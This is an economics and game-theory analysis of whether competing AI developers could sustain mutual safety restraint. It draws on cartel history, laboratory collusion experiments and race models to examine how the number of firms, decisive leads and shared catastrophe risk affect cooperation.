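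Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the 1980s, though not solely because of INPO, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, was also tightening its rules. Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that peer pressure was not enough without the regulator. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left.

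## Counting the firms and finding the one most tempted to break ranks

With more than two developers, each firm gets a smaller share of the gains from joint restraint, and a firm that breaks ranks can take business from more rivals. Economists have calculated how much this raises the threshold discount factor in two standard kinds of market.

### Two textbook thresholds

Suppose n identical firms sell the same product and would earn 36 a quarter between them if they colluded perfectly, so that each gets R = 36/n. In price competition, as in the two-firm case that Ivaldi and colleagues describe, undercutting wins the whole 36 for one quarter and nothing afterwards, provided the firm can serve every customer. Collusion therefore holds if

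(36/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ 36, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

In quantity competition, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls until buyers take it all. A firm that overproduces gains less than one that undercuts, because its extra output lowers the price it receives. Ordinary competition afterwards also leaves every firm some profit. If the price falls in a straight line as output rises, and every unit costs the same to make, then T = 36(n + 1)²/(4n²) and P = 4 × 36/(n + 1)². Putting these into (T − R)/(T − P) gives

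δ ≥ (n + 1)²/((n + 1)² + 4n).

| Firms | R | T and P, price competition | Threshold | T and P, quantity competition | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 36 and 0 | 0.5 | 20.25 and 16 | 0.529 |
| 3 | 12 | 36 and 0 | 0.667 | 16 and 9 | 0.571 |
| 6 | 6 | 36 and 0 | 0.833 | 12.25 and 2.9 | 0.671 |

In price competition, going from two firms to six raises the gain from a breach from 18 to 30 and cuts the loss in each later quarter from 18 to 6. In quantity competition, the gain also rises, from 2.25 to 6.25. But the loss in each later quarter rises too, from 2 to about 3, because six firms compete more fiercely than two. The threshold therefore rises more slowly than in price competition.

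A contest over AI capability is probably closer to quantity competition than to price competition. A developer with a somewhat better model wins some of its rivals' customers but not all of them, and it needs computing capacity to serve the ones it wins. Price competition would be closer if a slight lead captured nearly the whole market. Neither fits exactly, because both treat each quarter's sales as independent of the last, whereas a lead in capability carries over. Both also treat the joint gain as money to divide, but part of what developers gain from restraint is avoiding an accident that would hurt them all, and that benefit doesn't shrink when another developer shares it.

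To extend the running example to more firms, suppose each new developer brings its own customers, and a firm that cuts corners alone takes business worth 6 from each rival. R stays at 10 and P at 6, but T becomes 10 + 6(n − 1), so the threshold is 0.75 with three firms and 0.88 with six. The table shows the largest number of firms that could sustain restraint at discount factors from earlier sections, if rivals respond immediately to every breach.

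| Discount factor | Price competition | Quantity competition | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 33 | 7 |
| 0.82 | 5 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.69 | 3 | 6 | 2 |

### Numbers in the laboratory

People playing these games find it harder to collude than the thresholds imply. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier quantity-competition experiments and ran new ones with two, three, four and five firms, using the same design. They found some collusion with two firms. With three, output tended to settle at the one-shot equilibrium level. Collusion never occurred with four or five firms, and output was typically at or above that level.

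The theoretical threshold rises only from 0.53 with two firms to 0.64 with five, which seems too small a change to explain such a sharp break. Difficulty coordinating may explain it. A player who cuts output in a market of two can expect the other to notice and perhaps follow, but in a market of five the same player needs four others to follow and loses money until they do.

More time helps pairs of firms collude, but not larger groups. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 rounds and found that pairs gradually became more collusive, as an earlier experiment had reported. None of their four-firm markets became permanently collusive, and average output always stayed above the one-shot equilibrium.

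*Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reviews other experiments and reports that most also found more collusion with fewer firms. When participants could not communicate, Fonseca and colleagues found that output became more collusive as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two. Waichman and colleagues found that, without communication, pairs colluded more often than groups of three, but the difference was not significant among the managers they tested.

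AI developers can communicate, at least in public, and these experiments are a better guide to restraint without discussion than to restraint that firms have discussed. Cartels provide evidence of what discussion can add.

### How cartels lasted and why they ended

Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, surveyed studies of hundreds of cartels, along with detailed histories of nineteen industries. In samples that pooled many industries, cartels lasted an average of 3.7 to 10 years, depending on the sample, but many collapsed within a year and others lasted for decades.

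Evidence on whether cartels with fewer members last longer is mixed. In Richard Posner's sample of US cases, 52% of cartels with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64% of larger ones. Another US study found that cartels lasted longer in concentrated industries. Three more found that they lasted longer when their members controlled more of the market, which suggests that leaving out important firms may harm a cartel more than having many members.

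These figures don't show that large groups collude more easily. Prosecutors may catch large cartels more often, and two or three firms may manage without an explicit cartel, so they wouldn't appear in the data. High prices also keep weak firms in business, so collusion can increase the number of firms. Among the international cartels prosecuted in the 1990s, every one with more than about half a dozen members also relied on an industry association or a government to organise it.

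Cheating ended only three of the fifty cartel episodes in the histories of the nineteen industries, although it dominates the theory. Entry by new firms ended just over a third, bargaining problems about a quarter, war 15%, and legal action a little over 10%. In four other samples of international cartels, cheating and disagreement together accounted for 24% to 59% of breakdowns, but those studies did not separate the two.

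Monitoring still matters. Levenstein and Suslow think members of successful cartels invest so heavily in watching one another that cheating becomes a secondary problem. But developers who solved the monitoring problem could still disagree about how much each should hold back, or lose customers to a company that never agreed to hold back.

### The most tempted member

The threshold applies to each firm separately, so average patience matters less than whether the firm with the least reason to cooperate still prefers to do so. For example, an attempt to fix the price of aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, lasted only from January to November 1990 because one major producer refused to cooperate.

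Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, found that changes in individual firms' discount rates significantly affected how long cartels lasted, while market interest rates did not. We would expect this if one member in financial trouble can bring down an arrangement that the others could easily keep.

A developer that has fallen behind may be the one most tempted to break ranks. Suppose restraint preserves A's lead, so that A earns 13 a quarter when both restrain and B earns 7. Each still earns 16 from defecting alone (T) and 6 when both defect (P). A's threshold discount factor is then (16 − 13)/10 = 0.3, and B's is (16 − 7)/10 = 0.9. At a discount factor of 0.9, B is indifferent between staying and leaving. If B is also more likely to go out of business, its discount factor is lower and it leaves.

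A could keep B in the agreement by giving up some of its advantage. If A gives B 2 a quarter, B's threshold falls to 0.7 and A's rises only to 0.5. Developers might do this without cash, for example by letting the lagging developer train somewhat faster or by sharing expensive safety tools with it.

In the 2011 study, cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand varied were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheating were more likely to. Retaliation may partly be a symptom of problems that would have ended the cartel anyway. But compensation also suits AI safety because no developer has to cut corners to enforce it. The citric acid cartel of the 1990s required a company that sold more than its quota to buy from a member below quota the following year. Similarly, a developer that exceeded a limit on training compute could give up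 the excess amount the next quarter.

The least careful firm also determines the outcome in a model without repetition. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that each player chooses how far to restrict a risky technology, and that the loosest restrictions anyone chooses determine the chance of a catastrophe. A player with tighter restrictions than a rival reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it does better to loosen them. In every equilibrium in which players don't randomise, all of them choose the same restrictions, and only the preferences of the most reckless player determine which levels can last, so persuading the most cautious developer to be more cautious would achieve nothing.

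### Outsiders and newcomers

Outsiders can weaken restraint without taking part in it. Suppose an outsider takes 2 a quarter from each of the two developers when both show restraint, but nothing extra from a firm that cuts corners. R falls from 10 to 8, while T and P stay at 16 and 6. The threshold rises from 0.6 to (16 − 8)/(16 − 6) = 0.8.

At a discount factor of 0.9, restraint survives, because a firm that gains 8 by breaking ranks loses 18 later. Restraint would fail if the outsider took more than 3 from each firm. An outsider that takes 2 from each developer whatever they do leaves the threshold at 0.6, because T, R and P all fall by the same amount. The outsider's effect on the threshold therefore depends on how much more business it wins when the developers hold back. That might be very little for a safeguard most customers never notice, and a lot for a long pause in training.

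Restraint achieves less when more firms stay outside it. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three labs that each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. In its illustrative calibration, racing labs devote 50% and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one lab cuts its share to 0.06%, the level that would be best for the three together, the other two cut theirs only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If all three cut to 0.06%, it would fall to 6%. One lab's restraint therefore achieves about a quarter of the risk reduction that a rule binding all three would. The labs in this model choose once and cannot threaten one another, so it shows how much holdouts weaken restraint but not whether other labs could bring them into line.

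### Counting the developers

At the end of 2026, the three developers with the strongest public models are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and xAI bring the number of large US developers to five. All five signed the White House's September accord on AI safety, along with the chip company Nvidia.

The developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, are behind the leaders. Several of the strongest are Chinese. If the leaders have better models that they haven't released, they are further ahead than their public models suggest.

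Adding one Chinese and one American open-weight developer to the five large US developers makes seven. If a breach takes 6 from every rival in the running example, the threshold is 0.75 for the top three, 0.86 for the five and 0.9 for all seven. At a discount factor of 0.82, which corresponds to even odds that the contest ends in 2027, only the group of three could sustain restraint. The thresholds for the larger groups are probably too high, because a breach would take less from a small developer, which has fewer customers to lose. But leaving a small developer out is also risky, since it could win customers from every developer that restrains itself.

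The number of firms an arrangement needs depends on how long they must hold back. Suppose the closest followers are three months behind and keep improving at their usual speed. A six-week delay would use up half the lead, and a pause of more than three months would let them overtake the leaders. Followers that learn mainly by copying the leaders would slow down too, so the leaders could pause for longer without being overtaken.

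Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so the United States would probably need an international agreement. He reads Amodei as implying that a domestic slowdown could be enough. They disagree largely about how much time safety requires. A US-only group could plausibly sustain restraint while its lead lasted, but a longer slowdown would have to include Chinese developers.

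New entrants are harder to count. High profits attract them to a market run by a price cartel, and restraint on AI would attract them by leaving demand for more capable models unmet. Building such models takes a great deal of computing power, which keeps out most companies but not the large technology companies that already own it. An arrangement among today's leaders would therefore need a way to admit newcomers.

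### Would fewer developers be safer?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues make one of the clearest arguments for consolidation. In their model, an industry has a fixed pool of resources, and each firm divides its share between speed and safety. When more firms split the pool, they spend more of it on speed, so artificial general intelligence arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

Below a critical number of competitors, a firm can expect to benefit from achieving artificial general intelligence. Above it, firms race even though the expected value is negative. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it competes, so it may as well compete and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always makes artificial general intelligence arrive sooner, but the effect on the chance of disaster reverses at the critical number. With few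 firms, extra resources may make development safer by leaving more for safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A publicly funded developer that put safety first could also help, partly by encouraging private firms to slow down.

Gan also finds that adding labs makes each one less willing to slow down. A lab in his model accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard enough. The cumulative hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period, and a value of 0.12 means about an 11% chance of catastrophe. With two, three and four labs, the required reduction is 0.050, 0.083 and 0.106, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%, 75% and 81%. These figures assume that adding a lab doesn't by itself make the industry more dangerous at a given pace. If each lab adds its own fixed danger,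 labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in his calibrated cases.

Polborn reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In his model, a single developer is the safest case and two are the worst. Each further rival reduces recklessness, as long as the most reckless player values winning no more than it fears catastrophe. With many rivals, being slightly more reckless adds little to a player's chance of winning, but a catastrophe hurts that player just as much. In one example, the chance of catastrophe falls from 6.7% with two players to 3.9% with six. When a small advantage matters much more, it falls from 42% to 29%. An additional player who is no more reckless than the others adds no danger, whereas in Gan's model every lab adds some.

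None of these three models is a repeated game, so they describe how firms race when their actions don't affect their rivals' later conduct. In the running example, their results bear mainly on P, the payoff each firm gets from racing. If adding firms makes the race worse for all of them, P falls and the threat of returning to the race becomes stronger. With three developers, T is 22 and the threshold is 0.75, but if a three-way race paid each firm only 2 instead of 6, the threshold would return to 0.6. So evidence that fragmentation makes a race more dangerous doesn't show that it makes restraint harder to sustain.

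Fewer firms would still make restraint easier in most other respects. They could watch one another more closely and would have fewer terms to argue over. But how much a smaller number helps depends on how patient the firms are. At a discount factor of 0.9, six firms can already sustain restraint in both textbook models, so reducing them to three would not affect whether the threat works. At 0.69, three firms can sustain it in both models, while six can do so only in quantity competition, and barely.

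Which firms merge also matters. Combining two cautious developers leaves the most tempted one as tempted as before. Levenstein and Suslow's 2006 survey cites Jonathan Baker's point that buying out a "maverick", the firm most likely to undermine collusion, can make collusion easier in a way that the number of firms doesn't reflect. But a merger can also create a firm so large that the others can't punish it.

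Consolidation has serious drawbacks even if it works. The conditions that help three developers maintain safety testing would also help them keep prices high. Fewer people would control a technology that could become extremely powerful, and fewer competitors could expose a dangerous mistake or offer an alternative to staff and customers who objected to it. Undoing a merger is much harder than revising an agreement. The most tempted firm and the outsiders determine whether restraint holds, so giving them a reason to join would address the problem more directly than reducing the number of developers.

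## Checking whether one lead could decide the contest

Every threshold so far is based on the assumption that the firms play the same game each quarter, whatever happened before. If A cuts corners in the spring, the summer payoffs are still 16, 10, 6 and 2, and B can still punish A. In a race, though, cutting corners may put A ahead, A may carry its lead into its next model, and a large enough lead may end the contest. B's threat would then be useless because A would already have won, and more patience or better monitoring might not help.

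### When play changes the game

Game theorists model such contests as stochastic games. Payoffs in each round depend on a state, such as which firm is ahead and by how much, and the players' choices affect which state comes next. An ordinary repeated game has only one state.

*A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (Dutta, 1995) extends the folk theorem to these games for players who can see one another's actions. Roughly, patient players can still sustain any feasible and individually rational average payoffs, provided that the starting state does not affect what is feasible in the long run or how hard the others can punish each player in the long run. *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) proves a version for players who see only noisy public signals of one another's actions. In the games it covers, no single player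 can stop play from moving between all the states, so the others can ensure that today's state hardly matters in the distant future.

A race with a finish breaks these conditions, because nobody can leave the state in which A has won. Suppose a breach has probability q of giving A a lead, and that while both firms cut corners, a leading firm earns 30 a quarter instead of 6. At a discount factor of 0.9, a permanent lead is worth an extra 24 × 9 = 216 today. Restraint holds as long as the expected gain from a breach, 6 + 216q, is no more than the later loss of 36, so q can be at most about 14%. The table shows this limit for a permanent lead and for one that has a 25% chance of ending each quarter, and so lasts a year on average.

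| Discount factor | Highest q, permanent lead | Highest q, one-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 5% | 8% |
| 0.82 | 11% | 24% |
| 0.90 | 14% | 45% |
| 0.99 | 16% | Restraint holds even at 100% |

A very patient firm won't give up decades of cooperation for a lead that lasts one year. But patience also makes a permanent lead more valuable, so the limit in the first column never rises above one in six, however patient the firm is.

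Fast responses may do more than patience to sustain restraint. In *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, Pęski and Wiseman (2015) also prove a folk theorem for games whose rounds become very short while the players' impatience and the speed at which the state changes stay fixed. What the players can sustain in these games typically depends on the state they start in. For AI developers, what matters is how quickly a rival can respond compared with how quickly a breach produces a lead.

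### Adding a prize to the example

In the running example, a firm that breaches gains 6 now and loses 36 later, a net loss of 30. Now suppose the contest will end with a prize for whichever firm is ahead. Breaching is then worthwhile if it raises the firm's expected prize by more than 30. If the prize is worth 1,000 today, the breach only has to raise the firm's chance of winning by more than 3 percentage points.

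A small safety shortcut could raise a firm's chance of winning. In the model by Emery and colleagues, a lead makes winning more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and m measures how decisive a lead is. If m is 6, a firm level with its rival raises its chance of winning by 3 percentage points when it cuts its safety effort by 2% of the maximum. If m is 20, a cut of 0.6% is enough.

The prize of 1,000 is invented, like the other figures. It is ten times what permanent restraint is worth to a firm, which may be too low for a company that expects to automate most work and too high for one that expects a crowded market. With a prize of 100, a breach would have to raise the chance of winning by 30 percentage points to be worthwhile. A firm is also more tempted to breach if it expects the contest to end sooner. With a prize of 1,000, a breach needs to add only 1.2 percentage points at a discount factor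 of 0.82, and only 0.3 at 0.69. A nearer prize would probably also be worth more today.

The calculation makes several other assumptions, and changing them can help restraint considerably:

- The winner takes everything. If the loser gets a quarter of the prize, winning is worth only 500 more than losing, and a breach must add 6 points. If the loser gets 40%, it must add 15.
- B can't win back the ground it lost. If B's response recovers two-thirds of A's extra winning chance, the breach must add 9 points at first.
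- B takes a full quarter to respond. If B needs only a month, and A's advantage builds up evenly, a breach that would have added 3 points adds 1. A then gains about 12 in all, far less than it loses later.
- Cutting corners doesn't endanger the prize. If both firms start with an even chance, each percentage point of added risk that a disaster destroys the prize costs A about 5, so the breach must add another half a point of winning chance to make up for it.

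How long leads last is the hardest of these to settle. Rivals can catch up by copying published methods, hiring the leader's staff and learning from released products. But if the leading firm's AI does much of the work of building its successor, a lead of a few months could grow.

The prize is a smaller problem for safeguards than for training pace, because removing classifiers hardly improves a developer's next model.

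### What economists already knew about leads

Ivaldi and colleagues argue that innovation weakens collusion because a firm that expects to make a drastic innovation has less to gain from cooperating later, and its rivals will have less power to hurt it.

*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner, 1986) describes how firms can keep colluding through a boom, when undercutting is most tempting, by setting a lower price while the boom lasts so that there is less to gain from undercutting. AI developers could similarly ask less restraint of each other when the stakes are highest. That might preserve their arrangement, but it would relax safety effort just as the most powerful systems were arriving.

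Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, examined firms that each choose when to adopt a technology that becomes cheaper over time. Suppose the first developer to release a new kind of system earns 100, minus the cost of releasing it safely, and the second earns 40 in all. The safety cost starts at 90 and falls as research progresses. A firm that could wait until the cost reached 10 would earn 90 by going first. But each firm wants to move just before the other, so the first release comes when the cost is still 60. Going first then earns 40, the same as going second, so the rush has used up the whole advantage of being first. Fudenberg and Tirole found an exception when moving first gains a firm little enough, in which case both can wait in equilibrium.

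### Whether a shared catastrophe would stop the rush

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that once a race is under way, the risk of a disaster that would ruin everyone does not deter rivals at all, even though it seems like a good reason to wait.

In Tan's model, two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V to the player who deployed it. Otherwise both players lose D. If the loser gets no share of the benefits, the payoffs are

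Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is. But deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because players in it deploy even though they expect a net loss.

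Suppose π is 0.8, I is 8 and D is 200. The suicide region then covers values of V from 10 to 60. If V is 40, the leader expects −16 and the follower −40, so each player would rather lead. Doubling D raises the upper end to 110 and leaves the lower end at 10, so a worse disaster widens the range in which players race despite expecting a loss.

The algebra holds only if a player who waits is sure that the rival will deploy. Suppose instead that A assigns probability x to B deploying if A waits, and that both get zero if nobody deploys. Waiting is then worth −40x to A, and deploying is better only if x is above 40%. If D doubles, x must be above 70%, so a larger disaster does deter players who still have some confidence in each other. If waiting also preserves an arrangement worth 100, then even with the original D, A must be at least 83% sure that B will deploy before deploying is the better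 choice.

Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default and contrasts this with models in which the players can still choose to cooperate. The result therefore describes well what happens after restraint has broken down, but it is weak evidence that restraint can't last. Tan's conclusion that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work goes further than the model supports, because its players cannot base their choices on past conduct.

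The model gives a more worrying result when each developer thinks it is the careful one. If A thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and B's only 70%, A has another reason to go first, worth D × 0.1, or 20 in the example. That reason grows with D, so a frightening accident that raises D could speed up a developer that trusts its own system more than its rival's.

Tan expects that early in the race, a leader will slow down if monitoring lets it verify that its rival is far from being able to deploy. Near the finish, monitoring could instead panic a lagging player into deploying an unsafe system before the leader wins.

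Sharing the prize reduces this pressure. In the example, the follower would need about 45% of the benefits for the players to wait as long as is best for them jointly. Tan's other remedy is a deposit of 2D, which a player would forfeit by deploying without a safety certificate. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post a deposit twice the size of a global catastrophe, though smaller deposits would still help. Someone must also hold the deposit, so this remedy still requires an outside enforcer.

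### Cooperation in models with a changing race

In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) claims to prove that developers can sustain cooperation in a race. In the model, each developer chooses whether to cooperate, how much computing power to commit and whether to share information. Capabilities and a pool of shared knowledge grow over time, new developers arrive at random, and an audit detects defection 80% of the time. Under Theorem 1, a subgame-perfect equilibrium with permanent cooperation exists if shared knowledge grows fast enough, verification is cheap enough and punishment is harsh enough.

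The proof is only a sketch, and it doesn't fit the model. It applies Fudenberg and Maskin's 1986 theorem, which covers a stage game that never changes and players who see every move. In Young's model, developers' capabilities change, new competitors enter, and developers sometimes miss a breach. The sketch also gives cooperation, defection and punishment one fixed payoff each, although payoffs in the model change as capabilities grow. The choice between cooperating and defecting doesn't appear in the model's equations for capability, knowledge or payoffs.

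Theorem 1 therefore supports a much smaller claim, that sufficiently patient developers could cooperate if the payoffs were fixed and everyone could see everyone's conduct. The last step of the sketch is too strict even for that claim, because it compares the immediate gain with only one period of later loss. In the running example, it would require 4δ to be at least 6, which is impossible, although restraint holds at any discount factor of 0.6 or more.

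The 80% detection rate is the easiest gap to fix. It would lower the expected later loss in the running example from 36 to 28.8, so a breach would need to raise the chance of winning by 2.3 percentage points instead of 3. The changing capabilities are much harder to deal with, because a proof would have to show that the other developers can undo any lead that one of them gains.

Young proposes that members of a consortium regularly share their models' weights and training checkpoints. A member that broke the rules would lose access within 72 hours of verification. This might help because everyone would start from roughly the same point, so a breach would have less time to produce a lead. But Young admits that a developer could secretly train a model too small for monitors to notice and then scale it up quickly. That breach might be over before the punishment started.

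*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, marked as preliminary) models a contest in which one state can be ahead and a single discovery can end the competition. Two states accumulate knowledge through research, which also causes occasional accidents that hurt both. Each new discovery by the more advanced state has some chance of being "transformative AI", which ends the contest, permanently benefiting the winner and harming the loser. Nobody knows in advance which discovery it will be.

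The states can avoid a race by agreeing that the laggard will stop its research and the leader will share one older discovery each time it makes a new one. If either breaks the deal, they race from then on. While the deal holds, the leader is sure to win, the laggard gets knowledge without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

In one case Stafford and Trager calculate, research produces a discovery in 40% of periods, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the decisive one. The deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one, the laggard would rather race because it has a good chance of winning, and if the gap is three or more, the leader would rather race because it has little to fear. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 per period, the leader refuses the deal at every gap. Higher stakes can therefore help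 sustain the deal by giving the leader a stronger reason to keep the laggard out of the race.

Paying the laggard in cash doesn't always work. The leader keeps moving ahead, so the laggard's threat to resume racing weakens, and eventually the leader may stop paying. A laggard that foresees this won't make the deal. If the leader shares knowledge instead, the gap stays constant and the threat doesn't weaken. In some cases the deal holds even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, especially if the decisive discovery is probably far off or accidents would do great harm.

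Stafford and Trager compare their deal to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them and got access to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty shows that states will accept such bargains, but the leading powers already had nuclear weapons when they negotiated it, so they did not have to stop short of acquiring them.

The same is true of the leader in the model. It never slows down, and the model includes no safety effort for it to skip. Stafford and Trager show that some self-enforcing deals are possible despite an irreversible finish, but not that a leader would agree to the restraint that waiting periods would require.

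### Copying a rival in short and long races

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied how the length of a race affects reciprocity in *To regulate or not*. Firms race in pairs to complete a number of development steps. A safe firm completes one step per round and pays 1. An unsafe firm pays nothing and, in their main examples, completes 1.5 steps. Each round, the firms also share a market worth 4 in proportion to their speed. If nobody detects unsafe work, each firm earns 1 per round when both are safe and 2 when both are unsafe. When only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the safe firm earns 0.6. The first to finish wins 10,000, and a tie splits the prize equally. An unsafe firm also risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

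Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, in which firms tend to imitate others that earn more. Each firm in their model is always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe (tit for tat). A strategy spreads at another's expense if it earns more against an even mix of the two.

In a race of 100 steps, an always-unsafe firm finishes in about 67 rounds, so the prize is worth about 150 per round. A conditionally safe rival loses half a step in the first round and then matches the unsafe firm's speed, so it never catches up. Its retaliation lowers the unsafe firm's payoff per round from 2.4 to 2, a loss of 0.4 that hardly matters beside 150. In a race of a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.015 per round, so the same loss matters much more.

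Reciprocity therefore adds nothing in a short race. If an unsafe firm works s times as fast as a safe one, both kinds of safe strategy spread only when the risk of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), which is 78% when s is 1.5. Firms would earn more if all were safe than if all were unsafe whenever the risk exceeds 1 − 1/s, which is 33% at the same speed. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe firms take over even though this leaves every firm worse off.

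In a very long race without outside detection, the payoff formulas imply that unconditional safety spreads against unsafe firms only if the setback risk is above about 64%, while the threshold for conditional safety is only 25%. Some of that advantage comes from the generous assumption that a conditionally safe firm runs no setback risk in its own unsafe rounds. If it ran the same risk as its rival in those rounds, its threshold would be about 50%, still lower than for unconditional safety.

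Stafford and Trager object that this approach doesn't model strategic choice, because its firms copy success instead of planning ahead. The objection is fair, so these percentages are not thresholds for a subgame-perfect equilibrium. But a firm that did plan ahead would still weigh the same small loss each round against winning the prize.

A response in a short race therefore has to take away the lead. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) tested responses that do this. Safe firms could slow an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it or refusing to work with it, but they also slowed themselves. If the response was strong enough to stop both firms, it favoured safety throughout the range in which all would benefit from safety. Ordinary retaliation again made no difference. Safe firms could also speed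 one another up by sharing knowledge or staff, which has the advantage that nobody has to halt development.

### An experiment with a short race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han put people in a similar race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They analysed the choices of 338 online participants, who played in pairs. The payoffs per round were the same as in Han and colleagues' race without detection. Safe play moved a player forward one step and unsafe play 1.5. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a game lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100, but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90% for a player who had been unsafe in every round, and proportionally lower for a player who had been unsafe in fewer.

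Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. Participants chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, though the researchers had expected more safe play at 90%. Participants' general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either. In a version added later with a maximum risk of 10%, participants chose the unsafe option more often, 64% of the time.

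In a post hoc analysis, participants tended to follow their rivals. If a participant had just played safe, the odds that they would next choose unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just played unsafe as when the rival had played safe. This looks like retaliation, but it could also be self-defence. In the preregistered type of analysis, the estimate is smaller and just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

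The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, being further behind made an unsafe choice more likely, but the result is borderline (p = 0.048) and is no longer significant when the analysis leaves out the participant's first move (p = 0.113). After a participant's own unsafe choice, being further behind was estimated to make another unsafe choice less likely.

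The experiment doesn't test the folk theorem directly, because mutual unsafe play paid both players more per round than mutual safety, so returning to it was not in itself a punishment. The prize was also much larger than the other payoffs. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always play safe expect 59 each. If one of them is unsafe in the first round and safe afterwards, it wins by half a step and expects about 99. A direct test would need to make mutual safety pay more than mutual unsafe play in each round, then vary the size of the prize to see when people stop cooperating.

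## Getting to restraint: many possible outcomes, agreement and antitrust law

Even if an arrangement passes every test so far, the developers may keep cutting corners, because that is also an equilibrium. To reach restraint, each needs some reason to expect it from the others. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection.

### Restraint as a bet on an unknown rival

Suppose A knows only that B will either restrain until it sees a breach or always cut corners. A chooses between the same two plans. The table shows the total value to A of each choice at a discount factor of 0.9.

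| | B restrains until it sees a breach | B always cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains until it sees a breach | 100 | 56 |
| A always cuts corners | 70 | 60 |

If A tries restraint and B cuts corners, A loses 4 in the first quarter and then stops restraining. If B restrains too, A ends up 30 better off. A should therefore try restraint if it thinks there is at least a 4/34 chance, or about 12%, that B will restrain.

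A firm with no idea what its rival will do might treat the two plans as equally likely. Restraint is then the safer bet, or "risk dominant", if the gain from being right about the rival is at least as large as the loss from being wrong:

R/(1 − δ) − T − δP/(1 − δ) ≥ P − S.

Adding T and subtracting P on both sides gives (R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − S, so the condition is

δ ≥ 1 − (R − P)/(T − S).

In the running example this is 1 − 4/14, or 0.714, compared with the ordinary threshold of 0.6. Between 0.6 and 0.714, restraint can last once both firms expect it, but a firm that sees only a 50% chance of its rival showing restraint does better to cut corners.

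| Discount factor | Gain if the rival restrains | Loss if it doesn't | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30 | 4 | 12% |
| 0.82 | 12.2 | 4 | 25% |
| 0.69 | 2.9 | 4 | 58% |

The last row corresponds to a 75% chance that the contest ends in 2027. Two developers with that forecast could keep up restraint but would have trouble starting it. Starting is harder with more firms. If a developer has four rivals and each is 80% likely to begin with restraint, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 41%.

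Unlike the ordinary threshold, the stricter one depends on S. Raising S from 2 to 3 lowers the stricter threshold to 0.692. A customer or government could therefore help restraint begin by compensating a developer for going first, though the payment wouldn't help prevent a later breach.

Firms can also begin with a small step. Suppose they attempt only 25% of the usual restraint in the first quarter, so that every gain and loss relative to 6 is 25% as large. At a discount factor of 0.69, the confidence needed falls from 58% to 12%, because a mistaken first move now loses 1 instead of 4. But a rival that plans to abandon restraint later would also pass this trial.

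### What people do in the laboratory

Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette (2018) pooled the results of many laboratory prisoner's dilemmas in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. After each round, the games continued with a fixed probability, which served as the discount factor. People cooperated more when cooperation could be an equilibrium, but most still defected in many of those games. The stricter threshold predicted behaviour better. Cooperation was usually low below that threshold, while above it cooperation tended to rise as players needed less confidence that the other would cooperate, becoming common only when they needed little.

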